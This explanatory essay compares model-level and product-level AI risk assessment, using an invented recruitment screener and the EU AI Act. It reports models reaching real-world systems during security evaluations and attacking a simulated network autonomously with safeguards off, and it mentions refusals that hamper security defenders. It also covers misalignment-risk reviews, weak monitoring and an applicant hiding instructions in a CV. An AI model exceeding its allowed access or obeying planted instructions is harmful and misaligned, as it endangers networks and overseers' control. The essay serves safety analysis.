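# AI systems as socio-technical systems in risk management: affected people, deployers, operating context and foreseeable misuse

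## Risk assessment and the meaning of socio-technical

Risk assessment means working out what harm a technology or activity could do, how likely that harm is and how serious it would be. Engineers developed much of its quantitative method for nuclear power, and companies and regulators now apply it to artificial intelligence. With AI, they have to decide early what they are assessing. An assessor might run test questions on the trained model alone, or might also examine the product built around the model, the staff who act on its output, the organisation that bought it and the people whose cases it sorts. Those who prefer the wider scope often describe AI as "socio-technical", a term from research on British coal mines around 1950.

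### Hazard, harm and risk

Harm means injury or loss affecting someone's health, livelihood, rights or property. A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm. Risk also takes into account how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) explains the difference with a sea crossing. The ocean is a hazard. Anyone who crosses it in a rowboat runs a great risk, while a passenger on the liner Queen Elizabeth runs a small one, because the ship is a safeguard. The paper expresses this symbolically as risk = hazard / safeguards. More safeguards make the risk smaller but never bring it to zero, and what remains is the residual risk. The paper also counts knowledge as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole around the corner is safer than one who doesn't.

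Kaplan and Garrick hold that no risk, residual or otherwise, is acceptable in isolation. People take risks for the benefits they bring, and even a small risk becomes unacceptable if someone can get the same benefit more safely or reduce the risk at little cost.

### A recruitment screener

The rest of this discussion uses one invented example with invented figures. A vendor builds a recruitment screener on a general-purpose model, which can perform many tasks and be built into many different products. The screener reads each application and recommends either an interview or a rejection. An employer deploys the screener, and the employer's recruiters review each recommendation before they decide. Of every 1,000 recommendations, 40 are wrong, meaning that a careful reader with the full application and the job requirements would have recommended the opposite.

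The model here is only the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. The AI system is the whole screener, which consists of the model, the software that extracts text from CVs, the vendor's instructions to the model, the settings and the page on which recruiters read the result. The vendor is the provider because it supplies the screener under its own name, even if another company trained the model. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. An affected person is anyone the system's outputs affect, whether or not they use the system. Most affected people in this case are applicants, who never use the screener and may not know it exists.

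The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies, including its conditions. For example, the provider might specify that the screener is for sorting applications for office jobs, with a recruiter reading every file. The operating context is the setting the screener actually works in, including the recruiters' workload, the mix of applicants, employment rules and any other software the employer has connected. The same AI system can have very different operating contexts if one recruiter handles ten files a day and another handles three hundred.

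### Who writes the list of scenarios

Kaplan and Garrick, whose own examples come largely from nuclear engineering, break a risk analysis into three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and its consequence $x_i$, and the risk is the set of all of them:

$$R = \{\langle s_i, p_i, x_i \rangle\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

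They object to the common formula "probability times consequence" because it can give a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance the same score. The screener's error rate can hide a similar difference. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 applicants have had a career break. If the 40 errors fall at random, about two of them will affect that group. If the model handles gaps in a CV badly, all 40 could. The error rate is 4% either way, but the second case is close to a bar on hiring anyone who has had a career break.

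They also separate frequency from probability. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, such as 40 errors in 1,000. A probability, in their usage, measures somebody's state of knowledge. An assessor who has seen 40 errors in 1,000 at one employer still has to judge how far that figure will hold at the next. The fuller definition therefore replaces the single $p_i$ with a probability curve over the possible frequencies, so that the statement of risk includes the uncertainty about the frequency.

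None of this machinery produces the scenarios. People have to think of them, and Kaplan and Garrick are candid that the risk is whatever the table holds once it contains "all the scenarios we can think of". So whoever decides which scenarios go in has fixed the scope of the assessment before anyone measures anything. The choice also settles what evidence the assessor will go and collect:

| Scenario on the list | Evidence needed to estimate its likelihood |
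|---|---|
| The screener gives a wrong recommendation | Test applications with known right answers |
| A recruiter accepts a wrong recommendation | Observation of recruiters at their normal workload |
| The employer uses the screener for jobs outside its intended purpose | Records of what the employer does with it |
| A wrongly rejected applicant has no way to find out or object | Applicants' own accounts, and the employer's appeal process |

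An assessor who stops at the first row can report with some confidence that 40 in 1,000 recommendations are wrong, but still knows little about harm. Those 40 could lead to anywhere from zero to 40 wrong decisions, depending on how many of them recruiters catch. The total could exceed 40 if recruiters also overrule some of the 960 correct recommendations.

Kaplan and Garrick had heard this objection from critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of accident risks at American nuclear plants. The critics argued that the list of possible scenarios is infinite, any analysis is finite, and the danger lies in whatever the analysts failed to imagine. Kaplan and Garrick concede that the method has this limit, but reply that every alternative to building reactors needs a risk analysis with the same limit, so it cannot by itself count against reactors. They then add an "other" category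 for scenarios nobody has thought of and estimate its frequency with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, a university textbook, still includes this category.

The assessor estimates the probability of "other" from the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. In the simplest version, the assessor starts by treating every frequency between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After $n$ cases with no surprise, the expected frequency of a surprise is $1/(n+2)$, or roughly 1 in 1,000 after 1,000 cases. This calculation is sensible for a burst pipe, which people notice. It works much less well for the screener, because the employer's files usually don't show that a rejected applicant was suitable, so 1,000 cases with no recorded surprise may only mean that nobody looked. An assessor who tests the model alone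 has in effect moved the recruiters, the employer and the applicants into "other" without gathering evidence on any of them.

Risk in Kaplan and Garrick's sense also depends on what the observer knows. They give the example of a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching in was no risk, and people who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Two rational observers with identical evidence should arrive at the same answer, but a vendor, an employer and an applicant rarely have identical evidence. The vendor knows the test results, the employer knows how rushed its recruiters are, and the applicant knows what the CV left out.

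### What the coal mines showed

The argument for putting people and organisations on the list is older than AI. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute, a social research body in London, was studying how to raise productivity in British industry with little capital spending. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that productivity in the newly nationalised coal mines had not kept pace with mechanisation, men were leaving for factory jobs, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20%. Eric Trist, who worked at the institute, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner training there, examined why better equipment and pay had not helped in their 1951 paper, "Some Social and Psychological Consequences of the Longwall Method of Coal-Getting". Walker, Stanton and colleagues (2008), in *A Review of Sociotechnical Systems Theory*, describe the evidence as long interviews with twenty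 miners, along with managers and trainers.

Before mechanisation, a small group of miners did the whole job at its own stretch of coal and supervised itself, partly because no outside supervisor could have kept watch underground. Trist and Bamforth called this "responsible autonomy". The longwall method used large cutting machinery on a much longer face. It spread the men out along that face and over three shifts, gave each man a single task, and needed a new layer of supervisors to coordinate the work. The engineers had improved the technical side but broken up the self-supervising groups that made the work run. *Sociotechnical Systems*, the Talking About Organizations podcast's notes on Trist and Bamforth's paper, points out that no team could see the whole job any more.

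In the Haighmoor seam at Bamforth's old colliery in South Yorkshire, Trist found miners who had gone back to self-governing groups at a higher level of mechanisation. The men had proposed the staffing themselves, with union support. Absence was low, accidents were infrequent and output was high. Trist concluded that machinery does not determine a single form of organisation, and that designers should look for the best match between the technical and the social system.

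Interviews and good results from one seam are weak evidence for a general theory, and the rock conditions could explain those results. Trist, Higgin and colleagues provide stronger evidence in *Alternative Work Organizations*, a revision of chapters from their 1963 book. They compared two longwall faces at neighbouring pits, in the same seam and with the same cutting technology. On one face, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with its own task and pay. On the other, 41 men formed one team, rotated between tasks and shared their pay equally. Workers on the divided face missed 20.0% of possible shifts, compared with 8.2% on the shared face. Absence due to accidents alone was 6.8% on the divided face and 3.2% on the shared one. After an allowance for worse haulage, the divided face reached 78% of its estimated potential output and the shared face 95%.

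For risk assessment, how the divided face lost time matters more than how much it lost. The cuttermen earned by the yard, so they did not much mind leaving coal behind for the next group to dig out. The fillers earned by the ton and gave little thought to how their roof supports would hamper the men who followed. A quarter of working time at the face went on extra work that one group had made for another. Someone who inspected the groups one at a time would have had trouble finding the cause, because it lay in how the tasks and the pay interacted.

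Trist and colleagues acknowledge that they had only one face of each kind. They claim only the direction of the effect, not its size, and they expect the best divided faces to outperform the worst shared ones. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of rotating tasks from that of sharing pay, which would matter to a manager choosing between the two. But both are social arrangements, so the comparison still supports the main finding that, with the same machines, output and accidents differed with how people organised the work.

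Later writers turned this into the principle of joint optimisation, which says that designers should develop the technical and social arrangements together. Walker and colleagues explain that improving one side alone, usually the technical one, tends to multiply unplanned interactions, including some that damage performance. They also warn that loose usage has nearly turned "sociotechnical" into a buzzword. A usable definition of a socio-technical system is people, organisations and technology whose combined behaviour cannot be inferred from any one part. For the screener, that means the AI system together with the recruiters, their targets, the employer's hiring rules and the applicants. Including applicants extends the original idea, because the outcomes Trist named, economic performance and job satisfaction, concern a firm and its workers rather than the people it rejects.

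### Socio-technical risk in AI

In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) examined current methods of evaluating risk, including methods meant for AI, and found no risk formula with an explicit term for the social side. Their example is the loading of liquid hydrogen as ship fuel. An AI system predicts whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds and warns the control room, so that operators can act before an automatic shutdown. If engineers add a monitor to the AI system, the usual calculation tends to show lower risk, and they can easily overlook whether the operators are trained to respond. Flehmig and colleagues propose modifying the whole set of triplets by an "alignment" score between 0 and 2. A score above 1 means that people, organisation and technology fit together badly, which raises the risk.

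The gap they describe is real, but the score is probably the wrong way to fill it. A single number for the whole set of scenarios hides which one got worse, and Kaplan and Garrick had already argued that one number is not enough to convey a risk. Their triplets of scenario, likelihood and consequence can already cover the social side. "The operator ignores a correct warning" and "the recruiter accepts a wrong rejection" are both scenarios, each with its own likelihood and consequence. Somebody has to add them to the list and then find the evidence.

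Informed people disagree about how much that list should cover. Some would concentrate on the model, because its abilities and faults carry over into every product built on it. Others would assess the finished product as used for its intended purpose, as safety law does with many other goods. Systems safety researchers want to examine the people and organisations that control the system, and a fourth group would start with the people affected and work back to the technology. They disagree on four practical questions: whether tests of a model predict harm in use; whether a human overseer can count as a safeguard, especially when the AI system is an agent that takes many steps with little human direction; how much misuse a provider must foresee and document; and whether the provider or the deployer should do the assessment.

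## The case for assessing the model

People who want assessors to concentrate on the model start from the point that its abilities carry over between products. The model inside the recruitment screener may also run a coding assistant, a tutoring app and a bank's customer service. If that model can break into a company network, it still has that ability after the screener's vendor puts a CV upload form in front of it. The form makes the ability harder to reach, but the next product built on the model may have no such form.

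Most of their other arguments concern efficiency. Suppose 2,000 firms build products on one model. If each firm had to find out whether the model could help an attacker, it would need its own security specialists, and all 2,000 teams would measure much the same thing. Instead, one team can test the model before release and share the results. Few companies train the most capable models, so a regulator can follow each one, which it could never do with employers. And if the tests go badly, the developer can hold the model back from everyone at once.

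A tester can also repeat the measurement. The security firm Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges on real systems, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34. Nobody could repeat a study of one employer's recruiters so cleanly, because the staff and the applicants would have changed. Testers can also compare models from different companies. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks. According to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models.

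The provider of a generative model also can't assess it in any detail against an intended purpose, because thousands of other firms will choose its purposes later. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier researchers' remark that such models "have no specific predefined application, sector, or use case". The provider can still ask what is the most harmful thing anyone could do with the model.

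### From a dangerous ability to a threshold

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when somebody tries hard to get the most out of it. The developer starts with a harm, such as an intruder taking control of a company's network, describes how it would come about, and works out what the intruder would need from a model. The intruder might need it to find unknown flaws, write code to exploit them and reliably carry out a long series of linked steps.

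Next comes the threshold, which the developer should fix before it sees any results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that developers' safety frameworks name in advance the abilities that would make the risk intolerable without sufficient safeguards. OpenAI calls its highest cybersecurity threshold "Critical", and a model can reach it in either of two ways:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems, without human help.
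- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against well-defended targets, given only a high-level goal.

Testers then give the model tools and time, and often switch off its refusals, because they can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have done the task. For biological weapons, the Forum describes a test in which novices rehearse the steps of an attack with and without the model, to measure how much it raises their success rate. Finally the developer compares the results with the threshold and decides whether to release the model, add safeguards first or hold it back.

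Failing a task is weaker evidence about a model's capabilities than completing it, because a model that fails might have succeeded with more time or better tools. A cautious developer therefore acts once it can no longer show that a model is below a capability threshold. OpenAI did this before releasing Astra, when preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level.

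Tests also become less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI traces scores on MMLU, a well-known exam for language models, from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores. A threshold that a developer had tied to this exam would no longer distinguish a new model from an old one.

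### The EU Code of Practice

European law has adopted much of this approach. The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the abilities of the most capable models and can spread at scale through the products built on them. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025.

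The Code's safety and security chapter starts with identifying risks. Every provider must consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Providers must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and write scenarios for each risk they identify.

To analyse a risk, the provider gathers information that doesn't depend on its own model, such as research and past incidents, and runs evaluations on the model. It then sets out a scenario for how the harm would unfold and estimates the harm's probability and severity. Each of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets has the same three parts: scenario, probability and severity.

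In the third step, the provider decides whether the risk is acceptable. It compares its estimate with risk tiers it set beforehand, defined mainly by the model's capabilities, and leaves a safety margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider has to add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. It reports its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office and continues to monitor the model after release.

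All this sounds like assessment of a model, and legally it is. But the Code's list of what can raise the risk goes well beyond the model. It includes:

- the tools and other systems the model can reach, and how much human oversight it works under;
- how the provider releases the model, and how many people and businesses use it;
- how many malicious people might want to misuse it, how able they are, and whether attackers or defenders have the advantage;
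- how vulnerable particular groups are to its effects.

Under the Code, evaluators should also give the model the kind of tools it will have in real use and try as hard as a realistic attacker would. The strongest official version of the model view therefore already includes a good deal of operating context, but as the provider's estimate about users in general. A provider can foresee that employers will use its model to sort applications, but it can't know that one employer's recruiters will handle three hundred files a day.

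### The Zero Energy result

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 1 December 2026) provides the most striking evidence for testing models. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model attacks. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps to represent a company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute had planted a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but it planted none in this one, and experts reviewed the design for security.

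*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that each model started on a machine with network access but no login credentials for the company's systems. It was given nothing but the goal of recovering a protected form of the administrator's password for the research part of the network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before.

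How much does this say about real networks? The conditions of the test pull in different directions:

| Condition in the test | On a real network | Likely effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | The public version refuses many requests | Too high for ordinary users, closer for anyone who gets round the refusals |
| Automated protection ran, but nobody was watching | Some organisations have staff who investigate alarms | Too high where such staff exist |
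| A router error let the models reach internal services from the start | An attacker usually has to break in first | Too high for the whole attack |
| Credential Guard, a Windows protection for passwords, was off | Some organisations switch it on | Too high where it is on |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Most are larger and messier | Unclear, as there are more ways in but more to search |
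| No human helped the model | A skilled attacker can steer it | Too low |

The router error matters most. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the models in effect began with a foothold in the network, and that the institute will test starting with and without one separately in the next version. The present result therefore concerns movement through a network from a privileged position. Because no defenders were present, it also can't show whether a model would stay undetected or do lasting damage.

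The finding is solid within those limits. The rule that gave 1/(n+2) for surprises puts the expected failure rate on this network at about 1 in 14 after 12 runs without a failure. Applying the result to other networks requires a judgment about how similar they are, which more runs on Zero Energy wouldn't settle. The institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' abilities and considers that it supports OpenAI's Critical rating. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre tells all organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that their risk calculations have changed.

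### A low rating that rests on limited ability

A broader risk judgment in 2026 also rested mainly on evidence about model capabilities. Anthropic judged that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend, was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined that rating in its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training.

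This supports the model view, since the best available reason for calm was what the models could not do. It also means that the rating holds only until the next model gains the missing ability, and the Astra models beat Zero Energy the first time the institute used it. METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. No test of the model would reveal this weakness, because the company does the monitoring.

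METR had been harsher about a different claim earlier in the year. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its finding of very low risk from models automating research. A developer can run many tests without showing how they support its conclusion.

### Can one number carry the decision?

The simplest model assessment would be a single score with a limit attached. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes something close to this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wants developers to compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

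Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A lower perplexity is better. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* that OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, $L$, measured on its own internal source code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99. With natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of 2.7, as if the model were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens at each step. A later model, which scored about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1), began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity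 and Intelligence post* (2026).

The proposed score has three advantages: it does not depend on a limited supply of exam questions, it is available before the developer turns the model into a product, and it reflects efficiency gains that a limit on computing power, like the AI Act's, would miss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR calling the score a natural metric to track and set limits around.

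But a limit on perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, often by rewarding successful answers, which gives it much of its ability. thezvi points out that OpenAI's scores barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic (not the Kaplan of the risk analysis above), replied on 4 December with a sharper example. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and o1 share a score near 0.904. A limit on perplexity would therefore have treated them as equal, although Anthropic's internal capability index gives them 127 and 142.5.

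Jared Kaplan warned that a cap on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, which he thought might be more dangerous. Each company also measures on its own private code, so nobody can compare a figure of 0.76 at one company with the same figure at another.

OpenAI learned which abilities came with a score of 0.76 by building a model that scored 0.76, so it is unclear how a limit could be set in advance. The score could sensibly trigger closer testing, but it isn't a sufficient basis for a decision to release. It comes closest to describing a model alone, but it is also the least informative measure of harm. Better measures exist, such as attacks on a cyber range, but they all give the model tools, time and a target.

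### "AI safety is not a model property"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the general objection in their 2024 essay *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying a context. In their best-known example, a model is asked to write a persuasive email. It can't distinguish a marketing department from a fraudster, because the text may be the same for both. The link, the recipient and the sender's intention make the email phishing, and the model may not have access to any of them. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, in places like email filters.

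The same difficulty is harder to resolve in cybersecurity. Bianco (2026) complains in *The safety penalty*, a post on the blog of the security group Cisco Talos, that restrictions on models hamper defenders during live incidents. A vendor has an interest in saying so, but the problem is plausible because defenders and attackers often need the same code. OpenAI partly concedes the point by varying its safeguards according to who is asking. It offers a more permissive GPT-6.2 Astra to approved security users, as Thesis9 reports, and applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk.

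Defenders of model assessment can argue that some harms depend very little on a separate deployer. An attacker who runs a model for his own purposes is the deployer, so no employer or email provider stands between him and the model. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were using cheap open models and illegal resellers of access. Harm can also occur before there is a product. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. In such cases the developer may be the last party able to prevent harm.

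Both pieces of evidence need careful interpretation. The models that escaped their tests mostly used basic means, such as exposed passwords, so the developers' test arrangements and the victims' security habits mattered too. The National Cyber Security Centre likewise found that none of the weaknesses behind the recent attacks was new. Gandhi and colleagues argue more generally that capability tests have limited power to predict risk. They would add measures of how exposed a country is and how well it can respond, such as how quickly its organisations install security updates.

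Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a model's safety depends on its context, but a model can have a dangerous ability whatever the context. Model tests measure such hazards but provide little information about the conditions in which people encounter them. The tests are therefore very useful when a hazard is severe and anyone can access it, but much less useful when harm comes from an ordinary ability used in a particular office.

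### What this view would record for the screener

The vendor would start with the model provider's file, which covers the dangerous abilities the provider tested, how the results compared with its thresholds and the safeguards it added. Most of this has little to do with hiring, but it would matter if the employer connected the screener to its email and staff records, because an applicant could hide instructions in a CV to try to make the model use its other abilities against the employer.

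The vendor would then test the model on applications with known right answers. The record would show 40 wrong recommendations in 1,000, how many of those concerned the 50 applicants with a career break, and whether the model gave the same answer when it was given the same CV twice. If the model's provider issued a new version, the vendor could repeat the whole test before switching. This is useful evidence, and the check on career breaks could expose a serious fault before it affected any real applicant.

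The record would not include how many of the 40 errors recruiters catch, or what happens to an applicant they wrongly reject. The Code of Practice might not fill this gap either, because unfair hiring is not among the four risks that every provider must consider. The AI Act addresses it differently. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as a high-risk use, and that classification depends on what the product is for, regardless of how capable its model is.

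## The case for assessing the product in its intended use

Most product-safety law, like the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, starts from what a product is for. The manufacturer states what the product does, who should use it and under what conditions, and must show that it is safe enough for that use. People who would assess AI this way think the stated purpose supplies the context that Narayanan and Kapoor found missing from a model on its own. An assessor can tell whether a screening tool for office jobs rejects suitable applicants, because its purpose determines what counts as a right answer and who could be harmed by a wrong one.

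Assessing the screener for its intended purpose also identifies the vendor as someone who can act on the result. The vendor wrote the model's instructions and designed the page that recruiters see, so it can change both. It sells the same screener to many employers, so one correction reaches all of them. An employer who notices that the screener mishandles career breaks can usually only work around the fault.

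Medical devices show how this can work. The maker of an infusion pump can't visit every ward, but it can watch nurses use the pump, find out which buttons they press by mistake and change the keypad before the pump goes on sale. Supporters of the product view agree that operating context matters, and they likewise want AI providers to specify that context and test their products in it.

### Article 9 of the AI Act

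Article 9 makes this a legal duty for providers of high-risk AI systems. A provider must set up a risk management system, document it and keep it running for as long as the product is in use. In the Act as adopted in 2024, the work goes as follows:

1. The provider identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose.
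2. It estimates and evaluates the risks in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as an employer running applications for warehouse jobs through a screener built for office jobs.
3. It evaluates any further risks that come to light in the data it collects after sale.
4. It chooses measures aimed at the risks it has found.
5. It judges whether the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall.

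The provider also has to test the system before sale, against measures and thresholds set in advance, and consider whether it is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. Data collected after the sale feeds back into the earlier steps, so a single round of tests before launch isn't enough. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) therefore describes Article 9 as a continuous process.

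Much of the rest of the Act depends on the risk management system, which the Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls a backbone for the other requirements. The Act requires "effective" human oversight and data with "appropriate" statistical properties, and a provider can't tell what either word means for its product until it has worked out the risks.

Article 9 also limits the assessment to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design and development, or by supplying adequate technical information. Suppose an employer gives each recruiter three hundred files a day. The provider can design a page that makes recruiters open the CV before they accept a rejection, and it can state a maximum workload in the instructions, but it can't hire more recruiters. It makes sense to hold a provider to what it can change, but this leaves part of the risk to the employer,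 whose own duties under the Act are much narrower.

### From hazard to harm in prEN 18228

Article 9 gives little guidance on how to do this. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) found no specific method for calculating risk in the Act's impact assessment or in the Commission's recent guidelines. A European standard is supposed to fill the gap, and the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC issued a draft, prEN 18228, in May 2026. If the Commission cites the final version in the EU's Official Journal, providers who follow it will be presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

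The draft's introduction, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, describes its approach as risk management focused on product safety. The draft takes the idea of a risk management file from ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices. The file holds all the records the process produces, including the test plan, so that another person can later follow how the provider got from a hazard to a decision to sell.

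The definition of intended purpose covers the provider's advertising and sales statements as well as its instructions and technical documentation. If a vendor's instructions limit the screener to office jobs but its sales staff pitch it for warehouse work, warehouse work becomes part of the intended purpose.

For each hazard, the provider traces a chain to the harm. Here is one for the screener:

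| Link | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | The model marks down CVs with gaps |
| Risk scenario | The course of events that exposes someone to the hazard | A suitable applicant who spent two years caring for a parent applies, and the screener recommends rejection |
| Hazardous situation | The circumstance in which people are exposed | A recruiter has the recommendation on screen and must decide |
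| Harm | Injury to health, or interference with a fundamental right | The recruiter accepts the recommendation and the applicant loses a fair chance at an interview |

The chain is useful because the draft counts both the chance of exposure and the possibility of avoiding harm as parts of the probability. Suppose that 20 of the screener's 40 errors are wrong rejections of people with a career break, and that recruiters accept 15 of those 20. For an applicant picked at random,

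$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{situation}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{situation}) = \frac{20}{1000} \times \frac{15}{20} = 1.5\%$$

For one of the 50 applicants with a career break, the figure is 20/50 × 15/20, or 30%. The provider could get the 20 by testing the model, but could get the 15 only by observing recruiters. A provider who follows the draft properly therefore has to learn about the people who use its product.

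The count depends on the draft's definition of harm, which includes interference with a right even if the affected person suffers no material loss and doesn't know about it. Career breaks are more common among women, so a screener that marks applicants down for them may discriminate on grounds of sex. If marking an applicant down is itself an interference, the five applicants whom recruiters rescued also count as harmed, and the rate for the group is 40%.

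### Safeguards and tests

The draft ranks safeguards. VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, describes three tiers in *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026). Inherently safe design comes first, then protective measures, and information and training for users come last. For the career-break fault, the vendor could:

- hide employment dates from the model where the job doesn't require them;
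- send every rejected applicant with a gap to a recruiter who can't see the recommendation;
- warn recruiters in the instructions that the screener treats gaps badly.

The ranking reflects how much each measure depends on someone remembering it at a busy moment. Hiding the dates works on every file, while the warning works only on recruiters who have read it and have time to act on it. The second recruiter falls somewhere in between, and people disagree about how much such a human check is worth.

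VDE writes that Article 9 itself sets no priorities among measures. This is hard to reconcile with the article's fifth paragraph, which requires providers first to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then to control the risks they can't eliminate, and then to provide information and, where appropriate, training. The draft seems to elaborate on an order that the law already contains.

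The draft's chapter on testing includes a section on testing in real-world conditions. This means temporarily testing the system for its intended purpose and in its intended setting, outside any laboratory or simulation. Such a test can cover how people use the product as well as how the software performs, and it may require participants' informed consent. The screener's vendor could install it at one customer for a month, plant some applications with known right answers and count how many wrong recommendations the recruiters accept.

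That would be far better evidence than a test on stored CVs, but it has limits. The vendor chooses the customer, and an employer willing to host a trial may well have recruiters who handle ten files a day. Recruiters who know someone is watching probably check more carefully than usual. Article 9 also permits testing in real-world conditions but does not require it.

### Who decides what risk is acceptable

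Providers who follow prEN 18228 must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft doesn't specify any acceptable levels. It defines acceptable risk as a level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". It has sections on how to set the criteria and an annex on objective evidence for them.

A fixed limit on acceptable risk would not suit a standard that has to serve hospitals, police forces and schools, because an error rate that would be tolerable in one could be outrageous in another. It would also ignore the benefits of a product and the alternatives to it, which matter if, as Kaplan and Garrick argue, no risk is acceptable in isolation. ISO 14971 likewise leaves the manufacturer to decide what levels of risk are acceptable.

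A vendor whose product has a 4% error rate may decide that 4% is acceptable because it has a launch date to meet. Manufacturers of riskier medical devices usually have to satisfy an outside body before they can sell. A provider of recruitment software checks its own conformity with the AI Act, so no independent body has to see its acceptance criteria before launch, although the authorities can ask for the documents later. The best protection is probably to make the vendor write down its criteria before it sees the test results, so that an inspector can at least tell whether it changed them afterwards.

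These choices are political as well as technical. The European Ombudsman has pointed out that CEN and CENELEC must make "broader discretionary choices" about how much safety and protection of rights is appropriate. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure that the standards bodies work transparently, inclusively and accountably (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). But a more open committee would solve only part of the problem, because the draft leaves the most important number to individual companies, which set it in private.

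### The draft and the law in December 2026

*Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) warned that writing the standards could take several years. The Commission requested them in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service in *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026). By 21 October 2026 they had published one of the requested standards, on quality management, and the others were still in development.

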